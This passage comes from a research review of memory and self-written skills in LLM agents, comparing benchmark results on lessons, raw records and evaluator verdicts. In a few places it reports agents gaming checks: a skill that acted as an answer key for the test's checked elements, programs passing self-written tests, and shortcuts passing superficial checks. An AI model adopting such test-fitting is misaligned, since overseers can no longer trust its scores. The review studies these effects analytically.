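With the two stronger models, LEGO-Prover beat plain prompting by 6 to 8 points when the number of attempts was equal, but the lead disappeared when the cost was equal. A library might need time to grow before it helps, so the researchers also let plain prompting run until it had cost as much as a full LEGO-Prover run. With both GPT-4o models, plain prompting did as well or better throughout. They could not afford this test with o3-mini.

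These results show that reuse did not produce the reported gains, but not that agents can't reuse what they learn. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that MATH questions have little in common beyond what Python's standard libraries already provide. All the models tested are also far behind those of late 2026.

Evidence from other systems is mixed. DynaSaur, an agent that writes its own tools, set a record in 2024 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, but its developers reported little reuse of those tools. They had also allowed every agent 20 steps without adjusting for the cost of a step. The customer-service agent with Recuris's memory loaded stored skills on nearly all of its 86 held-out tasks, but the written skills added only about 2 points to its score, so frequent reuse doesn't prove that a lesson helps.

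### Skills written before the first attempt

The best-known evidence against self-written skills comes from *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The first version, from February, tested agents on 84 tasks in 11 fields and scored the results with automatic tests. Each agent worked under up to three conditions: with no skills, with human-written skills, or with an instruction to write down useful procedures itself before starting.

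Human-written skills raised the average success rate across seven combinations of model and agent software from 24.3% to 40.6%. The gain ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare, and success fell on 16 of the 84 tasks. Skills the models wrote themselves, tested with five of the combinations, lowered success by 1.3 points on average. Most of that fall came from GPT-5.2, which lost 5.6 points. The success rates of the four Claude models changed by between −2.1 and +1.4 points, averaging −0.3.

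The survey *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the 1.3-point fall as evidence that self-written skills encode "incorrect or overly specific heuristics". But the models wrote these skills before attempting the task, so they had no trajectory, failure or feedback to learn from. The experiment therefore tests whether a model does better after writing down what it already knows, not whether reflecting on experience helps. A later benchmark, SkillLearnBench, tests skills that agents derive from example tasks.

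The choice of tasks also widened the gap between the two kinds of skill. Reviewers ran agents with and without the human-written skills before accepting a task, and the revised version's rules exclude tasks that agents can solve without them. The benchmark therefore favours tasks that require knowledge models lack and so can't write down for themselves. For a task about finding flood-prone river stations, the human-written skill names the probability distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for floods and the functions that compute it. With this skill, average success rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. An agent could hardly have produced that advice by thinking about the task, though it might have found it through repeated attempts with good feedback.

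In the revised version, which covers 87 tasks, one session writes the skills and a new session uses them to solve the task. The first session may inspect the files but is told not to solve the task, so the skills still don't come from a completed attempt.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
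| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The losses from self-written skills are now 8 to 11.5 points, but it's doubtful that the content of the skills caused them. Li and colleagues examined 12 trajectories from the Codex and Gemini agents, and in 10 of them the agent never opened or mentioned the skills, so their content can't have misled it. The audit covers only a few tasks, chosen for their extreme results, and it doesn't explain why these two agents scored so far below the baseline. A few runs are also missing from the self-written condition, and they would account for 1 to 3 points if they were counted as failures.

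With Claude Code, writing a skill sometimes hindered the work. On one task, the first session had already built a correct 3D file in a temporary folder, but the trial ended while it was still writing the skill. On another, Claude Code confidently wrote in a skill that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and both solving sessions reported a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept millimetres, so the error partly reflects how they scored the task. The clearest success is also weak evidence of learning, because the skill listed the exact page elements that the test would check, which made it an answer key for that one task.

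### Skill libraries compared with earlier feedback

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tests skills that agents write after attempting tasks. It has 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. The researchers ordered the tasks so that they become harder and the early ones practise skills that later ones need. After each task, the agent sees the evaluator's feedback and can create or edit skills.

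All three models did better when they worked through the tasks in sequence than when the researchers reset them before every task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gain was 0.098 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.077 for GPT-4o and 0.058 for Claude Opus 4.7. These averages cover only the tasks on which the model produced a valid answer in both conditions. Scores rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field, all except Opus 4.7 in mathematics.

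An agent that works through tasks in sequence keeps its earlier tasks and feedback in the prompt, along with the skills it has written. To separate the effects of the skills from those of the earlier tasks and feedback, Guan and colleagues added a condition in which the agent keeps the tasks and feedback but can't write skills. They ran it with two models in three fields.

| Model and field | Reset before each task | Earlier tasks and feedback | Earlier tasks, feedback and skills |
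|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, law | 0.585 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, finance | 0.432 | 0.542 | 0.556 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, healthcare | 0.380 | 0.655 | 0.620 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, law | 0.556 | 0.633 | 0.595 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, finance | 0.438 | 0.403 | 0.460 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, healthcare | 0.422 | 0.658 | 0.631 |
| Average | 0.469 | 0.585 | 0.582 |

On average, the whole gain appears before the agent writes any skills. Both models improved with experience, but maintaining a skill library lowered each model's average by 0.003. The library helped both models in finance and hurt both in healthcare.

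Some of the gain from feedback may have little to do with better reasoning. On healthcare questions that require an exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 32% to 86% when it was given only earlier tasks and feedback. Such a large jump could come from learning what form of answer the evaluator accepts.

Guan and colleagues think that skills help with fixed procedures and strict output formats, but tie the agent too closely to old solutions on open-ended tasks. Agents with skills scored higher on exact-answer questions in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth. The advantage is slight because, judging from the scores, the lead was one question in four of those comparisons and three questions in the fifth. On open-ended answers, agents did better without skills in five of the six comparisons.

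The agents with skills also had the feedback, so the experiment tests only whether skills add anything to a record the agent can already read. On average, they added nothing. They might still be useful if the record is too long for the prompt. The comparison didn't include GPT-4o, so it can't show whether a weaker model would benefit more from the library. GPT-4o stored more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often.

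### Isolating the lesson

Reading a lesson is a poor way to judge whether it will help. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) compared pairs of skills that a model had extracted from the same kind of experience. When one skill scored at least 5 points higher in use, GPT-5.4 read the text and picked the better one only 15.8% of the time. The better skills named specific causes of failure and gave remedies that an agent could carry out, while the worse ones gave sound but general advice about procedure. This casts doubt on quality scores for large skill collections, which can't replace tests on tasks. In *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, GPT-5.2 rated more than 114,000 skills for clarity, accuracy and usefulness.

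To isolate the lesson, a researcher could run the same agent on the same held-out tasks in four ways:

- with no stored text, but with extra attempts that use up the same number of tokens
- with earlier tasks and feedback in the prompt, but no lessons
- with lessons drawn from those tasks and that feedback
- with a placebo, meaning irrelevant lessons of the same length and format

The same evaluator would have to choose the final answer in all four versions, so that none gets better feedback than another. The token count should include the tokens used to write the lessons, divided among the tasks that use them. A lesson that takes a million tokens to write adds 1,000 tokens per task if a thousand tasks use it, but a million if only one does.

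The placebo makes it possible to split the effect of adding lessons to a prompt into two parts. If S stands for the success rate, then

$$S_{\text{lesson}} - S_{\text{none}} = (S_{\text{lesson}} - S_{\text{placebo}}) + (S_{\text{placebo}} - S_{\text{none}})$$

A written lesson can affect an agent's performance through what it says and through the length it adds to the prompt. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) measures both effects. Agents solved 68.3% of data-science tasks without skills, 67.5% with model-written skills, and 66.9% with equally long guidance about office supplies. The content of the skills therefore added 0.6 points and the extra text took away 1.4, for an overall change of −0.8. The interval for the content effect runs from −2.2 to +3.4 points, so the content may have helped a little, but a large benefit is unlikely.

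Whether a skill's length or its content does the harm can differ between models. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) tested skills for web development against irrelevant ones of the same length. For some models, the irrelevant skills caused most of the loss that the real ones did, so length was the main problem. Other models handled the extra length, but the content of the real skills still lowered their success within two attempts by 1.1% to 1.4%. Shortening the skills would help the first group, but helping the second would mean improving the advice or removing it.

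Placebo guidance about office supplies controls for length and format, but it can't show whether the agent needed a lesson from experience or would have done as well with any sensible advice about data science. Lessons from other tasks in the same field are a stricter control, although they may mislead the agent. A fixed page of general advice would avoid that problem.

Several experiments come close to the full design. The CounterMem experiments by Pu and colleagues, described earlier, included shuffled records and a control with extra computation, but that control had no access to CounterMem's checker. Guan and colleagues equalized the feedback and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues equalized the compute, but neither study had a placebo.

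Bai and colleagues compared an agent without reflections to one that had them hidden on a quarter of its retries, and gave both the same number of trials. On ALFWorld, the agent with reflections had a success rate 7.1 points higher, averaged over all trials (interval 0.9 to 13.3), so extra attempts can't explain the whole gain. But the experiment only tested retries, so it doesn't show whether the gain transfers to new tasks.

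## Should an agent keep general lessons or the original record?

The evidence conflicts on whether general lessons help an agent more than the original record. In experiments by Guan and colleagues, agents did as well with a plain record of earlier tasks and feedback as with that record plus the skills they had written, so an agent might do better to store and reread the record without writing lessons. On household and app tasks, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that logs of past attempts usually worked better than the lessons that published systems drew from them. But when Kim and colleagues moved memories between coding benchmarks, general insights helped most and raw trajectories least.

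With the original record, nobody has to decide in advance which details will matter. A model writing lessons can only include what it notices, and it may overlook its own habits. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote notes on 26 kinds of robot task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash more than doubled its success rate by reading them. But GPT-6 Astra always closes the gripper fully on an object it has lifted, so it never mentioned this in its notes. The other models did not pick up the habit, which a log of the robot's commands would have included.

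### Records and skills on the same tasks

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, May 2026) compared stored records with skills on 180 tasks. The tasks form 30 families of six, covering code repair, web services, data processing, document conversion, research, and email and scheduling. The agent learns from three tasks in each family, then attempts the other three, which are harder. In one family, for example, the agent has to download a complete data set from a service that returns it one page at a time.

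| Role | Task in this family |
|---|---|
| Learning: basic case | Export all users from a service with numbered pages |
| Learning: missing ability | Read an event stream that uses a cursor and pages of varying size |
| Learning: different surface | Export orders while new ones keep arriving |
| Test: context shift | Export the full catalogue, with no mention that it comes in pages |
| Test: misleading shortcut | Fetch all monthly reports when the first page count can't be trusted |
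| Test: composition | Merge two regional order feeds and retry requests that fail |

After a learning attempt, a separate model call reads the test results and a shortened record of the attempt, and can write or revise a skill. The program then freezes the skill library so the agent can't adapt it to the test tasks. The agent also repeats the learning tasks with the finished library, a step Lei and colleagues call replay.

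Replay tests whether the skills help on the tasks that produced them, where remembering a detail may be enough. The context-shift tasks test whether the agent recognizes that it needs a skill when the request doesn't say so. In the shortcut tasks, an easy solution passes a superficial check but is wrong, and hidden tests check for that solution. The composition tasks require several skills at once.

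Claude Opus 4.6 did better on replay but worse on the frozen tests when it used skills that it had written itself and revised after failures. On replay, it solved 44 of the 90 learning tasks, compared with 35 without skills, a gain of 10.0 points. On the frozen tests, it solved 29 of 90 instead of 34, a loss of 5.6 points. It solved two fewer context-shift tasks, three fewer composition tasks, and the same number of shortcut tasks.

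Each test role has 30 tasks, so one task is worth 3.3 points and the 10-point fall on composition is three tasks. The scores are all whole numbers of tasks, which is consistent with each agent attempting each task once. Even if the skills made the agent fail five frozen tasks it would otherwise have solved, and solve none it would otherwise have failed, five changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in 16. The loss for this one model is therefore weak evidence that skills do harm.

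The averages over all ten models are more reliable. Four were Claude models, three were GPT models and three were Gemini models, none newer than Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| What the agent had | Replay | All frozen tests | Context shift | Misleading shortcut | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stored experience | 40.1% (first attempt) | 34.7% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 22.0% |
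| Records of its attempts | 48.2% | 37.6% | about 42% | 44.7% | 25.7% |
| Its own skills, revised after failures | 44.1% | 32.1% | 37.0% | 38.3% | 21.0% |
| Its own skills, revised after every attempt | 43.1% | 35.1% | 40.7% | 41.0% | 23.7% |
| Researchers' starter skills, revised after every attempt | 41.8% | 35.5% | 41.0% | 40.7% | 24.7% |

Skills that the model revised only after failures lowered frozen scores by 2.6 points on average. Eight models did worse, one did better and one stayed the same. The standard error across models is about 0.7 points, so luck in single runs probably doesn't explain the drop. But all ten models attempted the same 90 tasks, and a different set might give a different result.

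Most of that loss comes from the tasks with misleading shortcuts, where the average fell by 5.4 points. A skill records the procedure that worked on the learning tasks, and an agent that relies on it may not check for misleading shortcuts that those tasks didn't contain.

Records did best on both replay and the frozen tests. Their 2.9-point lead over no memory amounts to two or three tasks per model, and their lead on the shortcut tasks is too small to support a conclusion. Their 5.5-point lead over skills revised after failures is the difference in the table most likely to be real. Their 2.5-point lead over skills revised after every attempt is probably real too, if scores with records vary between models about as much as scores with skills do.

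But part of this lead may come from how the agents received their memories. The program gave agents with records the three from the right family, whereas agents with skills had to find the relevant skill in a library covering five families. The program also edited the records. For each attempt, it kept the first four events, the last eight and any that contained errors, removed the model's reasoning, and added the test verdict.

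Scores depended much more on the field of work than on the memory condition. Average frozen scores differed by 42.1 points between the easiest and hardest of the six fields, but by 5.4 points between the best and worst memory conditions. Records were especially competitive in document conversion and research. No agent solved any composition tasks in email and scheduling under any memory condition.

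### More updates and larger libraries

Revising the skills after every attempt, instead of only after failures, raised frozen scores by an average of 3.0 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. Eight models improved. This seems to contradict the finding by Zhang, Lin and colleagues that memories decline as a model keeps updating them, but their experiments involved hundreds of updates, while a skill in this benchmark is revised at most twice. At each revision, the model could also read the records of all earlier attempts in the family and was prompted to add to the skill instead of rewriting it.

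Revising more often did not always help. Gemini 3.1 Pro's replay score fell from 53.3% with revisions after failures to 41.1% with revisions after every attempt, a difference of 11 tasks. Even with revision after every attempt, the models scored only 0.4 points higher on the frozen tests with their own skills than with no memory, a difference well within the noise.

Revising the starter skills, which the researchers had deliberately left incomplete, also improved scores. When the models could not revise them, frozen scores fell by 2.4 points on average, and seven of the ten models did worse than without skills. When the models revised them after every attempt, the average rose to 0.8 points above the average without memory.

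Lei and colleagues tested whether short skills leave out too much by requiring the model to add or update a script, reference document or template at every revision. The libraries grew, but frozen scores didn't improve. The average difference from the no-memory score fell from +0.4 to −1.1 points for the models' own skills, and from +0.8 to zero for the starter skills. Both drops could be due to chance.

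Results for individual models varied widely. Gemini 3 Flash solved 25 frozen tasks with one of the largest libraries and 32 without skills. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 36 with the extra files and 34 without. Lei and colleagues think extra files help when they contain stable procedures, but otherwise distract the agent with details of old tasks.

### A procedure for the opposite goal

Detailed memories can also do much more damage than general ones. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared eight agents that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, including Hermes, an open-source agent framework with its own memory. An agent without memory solved a family of ScienceWorld tasks in which the agent has to find a living thing. On the same tasks, Hermes retrieved a step-by-step procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite goal, followed it exactly, and scored −100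 with Flash and −80 with Pro.

Hermes's memory also lowered its scores elsewhere. With Pro, Hermes averaged 55.8 on ScienceWorld, compared with 80.6 for the agent without memory. It completed 35.8% of AppWorld's ordinary test tasks, compared with 66.9% for the agent without memory.

STRATA, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, stores experience at three levels: single actions and code snippets, procedures for whole tasks, and general frameworks that cover a group of similar procedures. To choose what to show the agent, it scores each entry n against the new task q:

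$$s(q,n) = 0.40\,C + 0.25\,A + 0.30\,T + 0.05\,L$$

C measures how closely the task's text resembles the entry's content, and A measures how closely that text resembles the entry's description of when to apply it. T is the overlap between the task's tags and the entry's tags, which name the app, the object and the operation. L is the overlap in words. Instructions for melting tin and solidifying tin use almost the same words, so the tags are needed to tell them apart. If no entry scores at least 0.35, the agent gets no memory.

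The tags lower the score of an opposite procedure but don't always keep it out of the prompt, so STRATA also links procedures with opposite operations, such as heating and cooling. When it retrieves one, it also shows the other, with a warning not to confuse them.

These links raised STRATA's ScienceWorld score with Pro from 78.7 to 96.7. Without them, the system did no better than an agent with no memory. On ALFWorld, whose tasks include opposite operations such as heating and cooling, the score rose from 89.5 to 98.6. On WebArena, which has few opposite operations, it rose by only 1.8 points.

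The ScienceWorld result comes from 23 tasks, so two tasks that went from −100 to 100 could account for almost all of an 18-point gain in the average. The experiment also doesn't show that links would have helped Hermes, because the researchers tested them only in their own system. Their rule covers two pairs of opposites, heat/cool and create/delete, and neither obviously applies to a search for a living thing. In three test cases designed as traps, STRATA showed the right procedure together with the warning, but the model still had to follow the warning.

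Zhu and colleagues see a trade-off here. An agent can carry out a concrete procedure directly, which makes the procedure both useful and dangerous, while abstract advice is safer but weaker. A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose an agent scores s without memory, g if it copies a procedure that fits the new task, and w if it copies one that doesn't. If the procedure fits with probability q, copying it pays off when

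$$q > \frac{s - w}{g - w}$$

Suppose an agent scores 80 without memory, 100 when it copies a procedure that fits the task, and −100 when it copies one that doesn't. Copying raises its average score only if the procedure fits more than 90% of the time. If a bad copy scores zero instead, that threshold falls to 80%, or to 20% for an agent that scores only 20 without memory. A weak agent can therefore copy much more freely than a strong one. General advice usually changes the score less in either direction, so following it in the wrong place does less harm.

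### Near tasks and distant tasks

An old procedure should be less likely to fit a new task the more that task differs from the old one. Records should therefore work best on similar tasks and general lessons on less similar ones, which could explain why the studies conflict. The results at the start of this section fit that pattern, since the household tasks were similar to the stored attempts and the coding memories came from other benchmarks. But the two studies also used different models and different lessons, so task similarity may not be why their results differ.

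Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MemTransfer*, varied the distance but kept the model and tasks the same. In 100 navigation tasks, an agent had to find items in a simulated warehouse. Its memory came from a route planner's near-perfect demonstrations, not from its own attempts. The model, Intern-S2-Preview-397B, received these demonstrations in several forms.

When the agent started where the demonstration had started, it succeeded on 95.3% of tasks with the whole record in its prompt, and on 100% when the program showed it the part of the record that matched its current view. From a new starting point, both success rates fell by 48 to 49 percentage points. A written summary of the locations of items and passages led to a lower score from the original starting point, but that score barely changed from the new one. The items stay in the same place wherever the agent begins, while a recorded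 sequence of turns only works from the right position.

This supports the idea that records lose their advantage with distance, but not that general lessons then work better. The summary described only this warehouse and would be useless in another. Tang and colleagues also tested general knowledge about navigation, such as approaching items through open aisles, and it did not consistently help.

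A blocked aisle had the opposite effect to a new starting point. With summaries, the agent kept only 39.3% of its open-route success rate, compared with 56% to 58% with records. An agent that remembered only its last six steps kept 44.8%. Both changes make the new task less like the demonstration, so we can't predict which form of memory will work better just from how much the task differs.

More varied records can also help when a new starting point is far from the recorded ones. When the agent had four demonstrations of each task, from different starting points, instead of a single demonstration, the version that retrieved matching stretches gained 14.3 points at the new start, while no other form of memory gained more than 1.3. Replacing half of these demonstrations with ones from other tasks lowered success for both kinds of record.

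### Choosing the level of detail by similarity

In January 2026, Liang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How to Remember*, had already built an agent on the idea that near tasks call for detail and distant ones for general advice. It stores experience at three levels:

- **Level 0:** the raw trajectories
- **Level 1:** memories of individual episodes, including the steps
- **Level 2:** general scripts, which the system makes by grouping similar tasks, merging their memories and leaving out the specifics

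For a new task, the system looks for the stored memory that is most similar to it:

$$m_{\text{reuse}} = \arg\max_{m \in H_\ell,\; 0 \le \ell \le 2} \text{sim}(\tau_{\text{new}}, m)$$

Here τ_new is the new task, and H_ℓ is the set of memories at level ℓ. If the agent has done something very similar before, it should get the detailed memory of that episode; otherwise, the closest match should be a general script. The choice depends on how well the similarity measure works, and a procedure for heating tin looks very similar to a task about cooling it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the rule by hand and suggest that future systems should learn to choose the level.

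The whole system raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on ALFWorld from 62.9% to 90.7% in familiar rooms and from 66.4% to 90.3% in new ones. However, it also uses a second model trained to write memories, so we can't tell from these gains how much the choice of level contributed.

A more direct test of the idea used memories from ALFWorld in BabyAI, a simple grid world where the agent follows instructions such as fetching an object. The agent succeeded on 16 of 96 tasks (16.7%) without memory, 13 (13.5%) with detailed memories and 17 (17.7%) with general ones. Liang and colleagues conclude that abstraction is essential for transfer between distant tasks, but differences this small can easily be luck.

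### What distance does not explain

Several results conflict with the idea that distance determines the best form of memory. Liang and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B raw trajectories from training tasks. On ALFWorld, these raised success by 12 points in familiar rooms and 16 points in new ones, so the greater distance did no harm. ScienceWorld's test tasks are also new versions of familiar types, but there the trajectories lowered the average score from 19.2 to 17.6, and by 2.0 points for the larger Qwen3-32B. These losses are small, but they are averages over 1,819 test tasks. One reason for them may be that a wrong action in ScienceWorld can bring a heavy penalty, whereas a wrong command in ALFWorld often has no effect.

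*Memory Tax* (2026) finds a similar difference between domains. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, learned from each benchmark's training tasks and then attempted its test tasks, which were about equally far from the training tasks in both domains. Workflows and strategies could beat retrieved trajectories on web tasks, but several of the same methods did worse than trajectories on tasks with apps and other tools. Web records tend to be long, so shortening them may help more, while tool use depends on exact commands that a summary can lose.

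SkillEvolBench provides mixed evidence on whether the advantage of original records shrinks as tasks become less like the old ones. Records lead skills revised after every attempt by 5.1 points on replay, where the agent repeats old tasks, and by 2.5 points on the harder frozen tests. But their lead over skills revised only after failures grows from 4.1 points on replay to 5.5 on the frozen tests.

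Memory of a very similar task can still mislead an agent if the world has changed since. *Experience Rot* (2026) uses tasks that agents solved 3% to 10% of the time without experience from an earlier task. With one valid earlier task in the conversation, they almost always succeeded. When that experience was out of date, they succeeded 46% of the time. The rate fell to 33% with three outdated tasks and 26% with ten, because agents relied more on a tool they had used more often. Outdated experience also lost much of its value when agents received it as a file of notes, retrieved entries or a script, so changing its form did not protect them.

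These results make more sense if a memory's usefulness depends on whether its details still hold and how much harm acting on them does when they don't. The distance between the old task and the new one is a rough guide to this. A new starting point invalidates a recorded sequence of turns but not the location of a shelf, and a blocked aisle can make a written route wrong while much of a recorded one remains useful.

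### Keeping both

An agent can store both general lessons and the original record, because text takes up little space. *Principles that Guide, Actions that Inform* (2026) describes a memory with four levels, from raw trajectories through episodes and procedures to general principles. Each principle stays linked to the trajectories it came from. In the paper's ScienceWorld example, the system turns several attempts at mixing pigments into a procedure and then a principle.

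These links let a model check a lesson against the original evidence when revising it, which should prevent some of the damage from repeated rewriting. Access to the evidence may also partly explain why extra revisions helped in SkillEvolBench.

The program still has to select what goes in the prompt, and most comparisons can't show whether lessons or records work better there. The lessons and records often come from different episodes, so a difference in the agents' scores may come from the choice of episode. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) avoids this problem by selecting a past trajectory for each new task and changing only the form in which the agent receives it. It measures both the outcome and the cost.

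## Does a lesson need a reliable verdict on the attempt?

An agent can learn the wrong thing from either a stored lesson or a stored record if it mistakes a failed attempt for a success. For example, the customer-service agent that requested an exchange with the original item's identifier ended by confirming the exchange. An evaluator that read only this closing message would count the attempt as a success. The reflector would then look for the steps that made it succeed, and might conclude that an exchange needs the identifier shown in the order. The agent would apply this false rule to every exchange, just as it would apply a correct one.

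In many systems, the verdict also determines what kind of lesson the model writes. ReasoningBank uses one prompt for successes and another for failures. After a success, *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) prompts the model for the key decisions and evidence that each was necessary. After a failure, it prompts the model for the decisions that caused the failure. If the verdict is wrong, the model has to explain a success or failure that didn't happen.

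### How many lessons rest on a wrong verdict

The share of false lessons depends on the agent as well as on the evaluator. Suppose the agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts. The evaluator accepts a share t of the successful attempts and, by mistake, a share f of the failed ones, which is its false-positive rate. The share of "success" lessons that really come from failures is then

$$F = \frac{(1-p)\,f}{(1-p)\,f + p\,t}$$

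The table applies this to an evaluator that accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures.

| Agent's success rate | Attempts accepted, out of 100 | Accepted attempts that failed | False "success" lessons | False "failure" lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 18 | 67% | 1% |
| 30% | 41 | 14 | 34% | 5% |
| 80% | 76 | 4 | 5% | 33% |

With the same evaluator, two-thirds of the weakest agent's success lessons wrongly treat a failure as a success, compared with only one in twenty of the strongest agent's. But the strongest agent fails so rarely that a third of its supposed failures are successes that the evaluator rejected.

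The error can also compound. If false lessons lower an agent's success rate from 30% to 20%, the share of success lessons that are false rises from 34% to 47%. If good lessons instead raise the success rate to 50%, that share falls to 18%. The same evaluator can therefore help one agent improve steadily while another gets worse.

A lesson from a misjudged attempt can be harmless, because most steps in a failed attempt may be sound. The formula gives the share of lessons based on wrong verdicts. That share is an upper limit on the damage from wrong verdicts only if the other lessons are good.

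### Where the verdict comes from

A verdict can come from software tests, the environment's reward, another model or the agent itself. Tests and rewards are based on what happened rather than on what the agent reports, but they cover only what somebody thought to check. In Reflexion, wrong programs sometimes passed tests that the model had written itself. A simulator's reward can be exact because researchers wrote the goal into the program. An agent doing real work has no answer key like the one Hippo's judge used, and may have only a customer's rating. The agent's own judgment is always available, but it requires the model that made a mistake to notice it, and models without outside feedback often change right answers to wrong ones.

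*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these options directly, using three agents that ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini. One answered 2,392 questions about hospital records by writing code, one planned a car's path in 2,000 traffic scenes, and one classified 1,200 samples of network traffic by type of attack. The agents stored past tasks with their solutions instead of written lessons, but the question of what to let into memory is the same.

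| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a model judge accepted | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Checking against the correct answer beat the model judge by 3 to 14 points. Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, and clearly worse for two of the agents. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to agents producing solutions much like the stored ones when the tasks are very similar, a pattern that also appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. A wrong solution in memory therefore leads to another wrong solution, which also enters the memory unless a check keeps it out.

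The sizes of the memories show how lenient the judge was. It accepted about 1,780 of the hospital agent's attempts, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 58% of the new records were wrong. The agent still scored almost twice as high as it did without them. In the driving task, at least a quarter of the new records were wrong, yet the agent did worse than with its original memory. The difference may be because the driving agent saw only one past record for each task, while the hospital agent saw four, so one bad record did less damage to its answers.

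How well a model judges an attempt depends on what it can see. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because their text was identical. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. Faults in real trajectories are harder to find than single errors planted in a scripted process, but an evaluator that reads only the final reply can't detect faults that leave the reply unchanged.

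### Skills from self-feedback and from a teacher

For lessons that have to work on new instances, the most systematic comparison of feedback comes from Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*. Their benchmark of April 2026 has 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms, planning trips and finding vulnerable software components, with 100 instances in total and an automatic check for each. They kept only instances that an agent without skills solved at most half the time in ten runs, and that an agent with human-written skills could solve at least once. A model reads the task's instructions and one instance and writes skills by one of four methods:

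- One-shot: it writes the skills in a single pass, with no feedback.
- Self-feedback: it attempts the task with its skills, reviews the trajectory and revises them once.
- Teacher feedback: after a failed attempt, it questions a teacher that has the human-written skills and gives hints without revealing them, for up to two rounds.
- Skill Creator: it follows a procedure from Anthropic that covers analysis of the task, a search for special cases, writing and automated checks.

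Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used the skills on all the instances. Without skills it solved 10.2%, and with human-written skills 74.5%.

| Method | Skills by three Claude models | Skills by three Gemini models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 32.4% | 28.4% | 30.4% |
| Self-feedback | 29.8% | 32.4% | 31.1% |
| Teacher feedback | 34.3% | 20.7% | 27.5% |
| Skill Creator | 22.2% | 32.4% | 27.3% |

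The best single combination, one-shot skills written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 38.8% without a verdict of any kind. That closes about 45% of the gap between no skills and human-written skills, but luck probably contributed, since this was the best of 24 combinations. On average, even the best method closes only about a third of the gap. Skills that the models wrote after attempting the task and reviewing the attempt scored only 0.6 points higher than skills they wrote in a single pass.

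All the methods raised the average far above 10.2%, whereas self-written skills had not helped in SkillsBench, the source of 17 of the 20 tasks. Zhong and colleagues modified those tasks and selected for low scores when agents had no skills, which leaves more room for improvement.

The gains came mostly from tasks with a fixed procedure. On court forms, the agent solved no instances without skills and 33% to 69% with them, depending on the method. On more open-ended tasks, model-written skills could do harm. The agent planned two of five trips successfully without skills (40%), but only 9 of 120 with model-written skills (7.5%). When it had to organize messy files, it succeeded in two of six attempts without skills (33%) and 16 of 144 with model-written ones (11%). The baselines are very uncertain because they rest on only five or six attempts. Human-written skills raised the scores on these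 two tasks to 60% and 50%, so the agent could follow good advice.

The skills worked about as well on new instances as on the one the writing model had seen, so overfitting to that example doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Instead, the skills seem to have left out steps that every instance needs. One exception was a skill about earthquakes, in which Claude Opus 4.6 specified a particular tectonic plate and map projection. That skill failed on instances that needed different ones.

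Zhong and colleagues also extended two of the methods to four rounds, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the skills for three office tasks. With self-feedback, accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply. With teacher feedback, it kept rising until the fourth round. They conclude that a model drifts when it revises its skills without new information.

This doesn't show that a reliable verdict would have prevented the drift. The teacher knew the human-written solution and could give hints about it, which is much more information than a verdict of failure. No version of the experiment gave the model only the result. The main results are also less favourable to the teacher, whose feedback helped the Claude models and hurt the Gemini models. This may be partly because the agent ignored more of the skills from this method than from any other.

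### A robot that judges its own attempts

*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, a robot study from November 2026, includes a test that withheld only the result. In the study, GPT-6 Astra controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images and measurements of the robot's position. It starts with a task memory, which another copy of the model writes from one demonstration, listing the stages of the task and describing what the finished task looks like. After each training episode, GPT-6 Astra rewrites a second set of notes about what worked and what went wrong. In the main test, with official results available during training, these notes raised its success rate on 510 test episodes from 46.7% to 81.7%.

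GPT-6 Astra worked through 20 scenes of each of eight tasks twice, once with the official result after every episode and once without. In four of the tasks, the layout also changed between scenes. On the last five scenes of those four tasks, the robot succeeded in 7 of 20 episodes (35%) with the task memory alone, 16 (80%) with notes based on its own assessment, and 19 (95%) with notes based on official results. The notes based on self-assessment therefore achieved three-quarters of the gain achieved by those based on official results.

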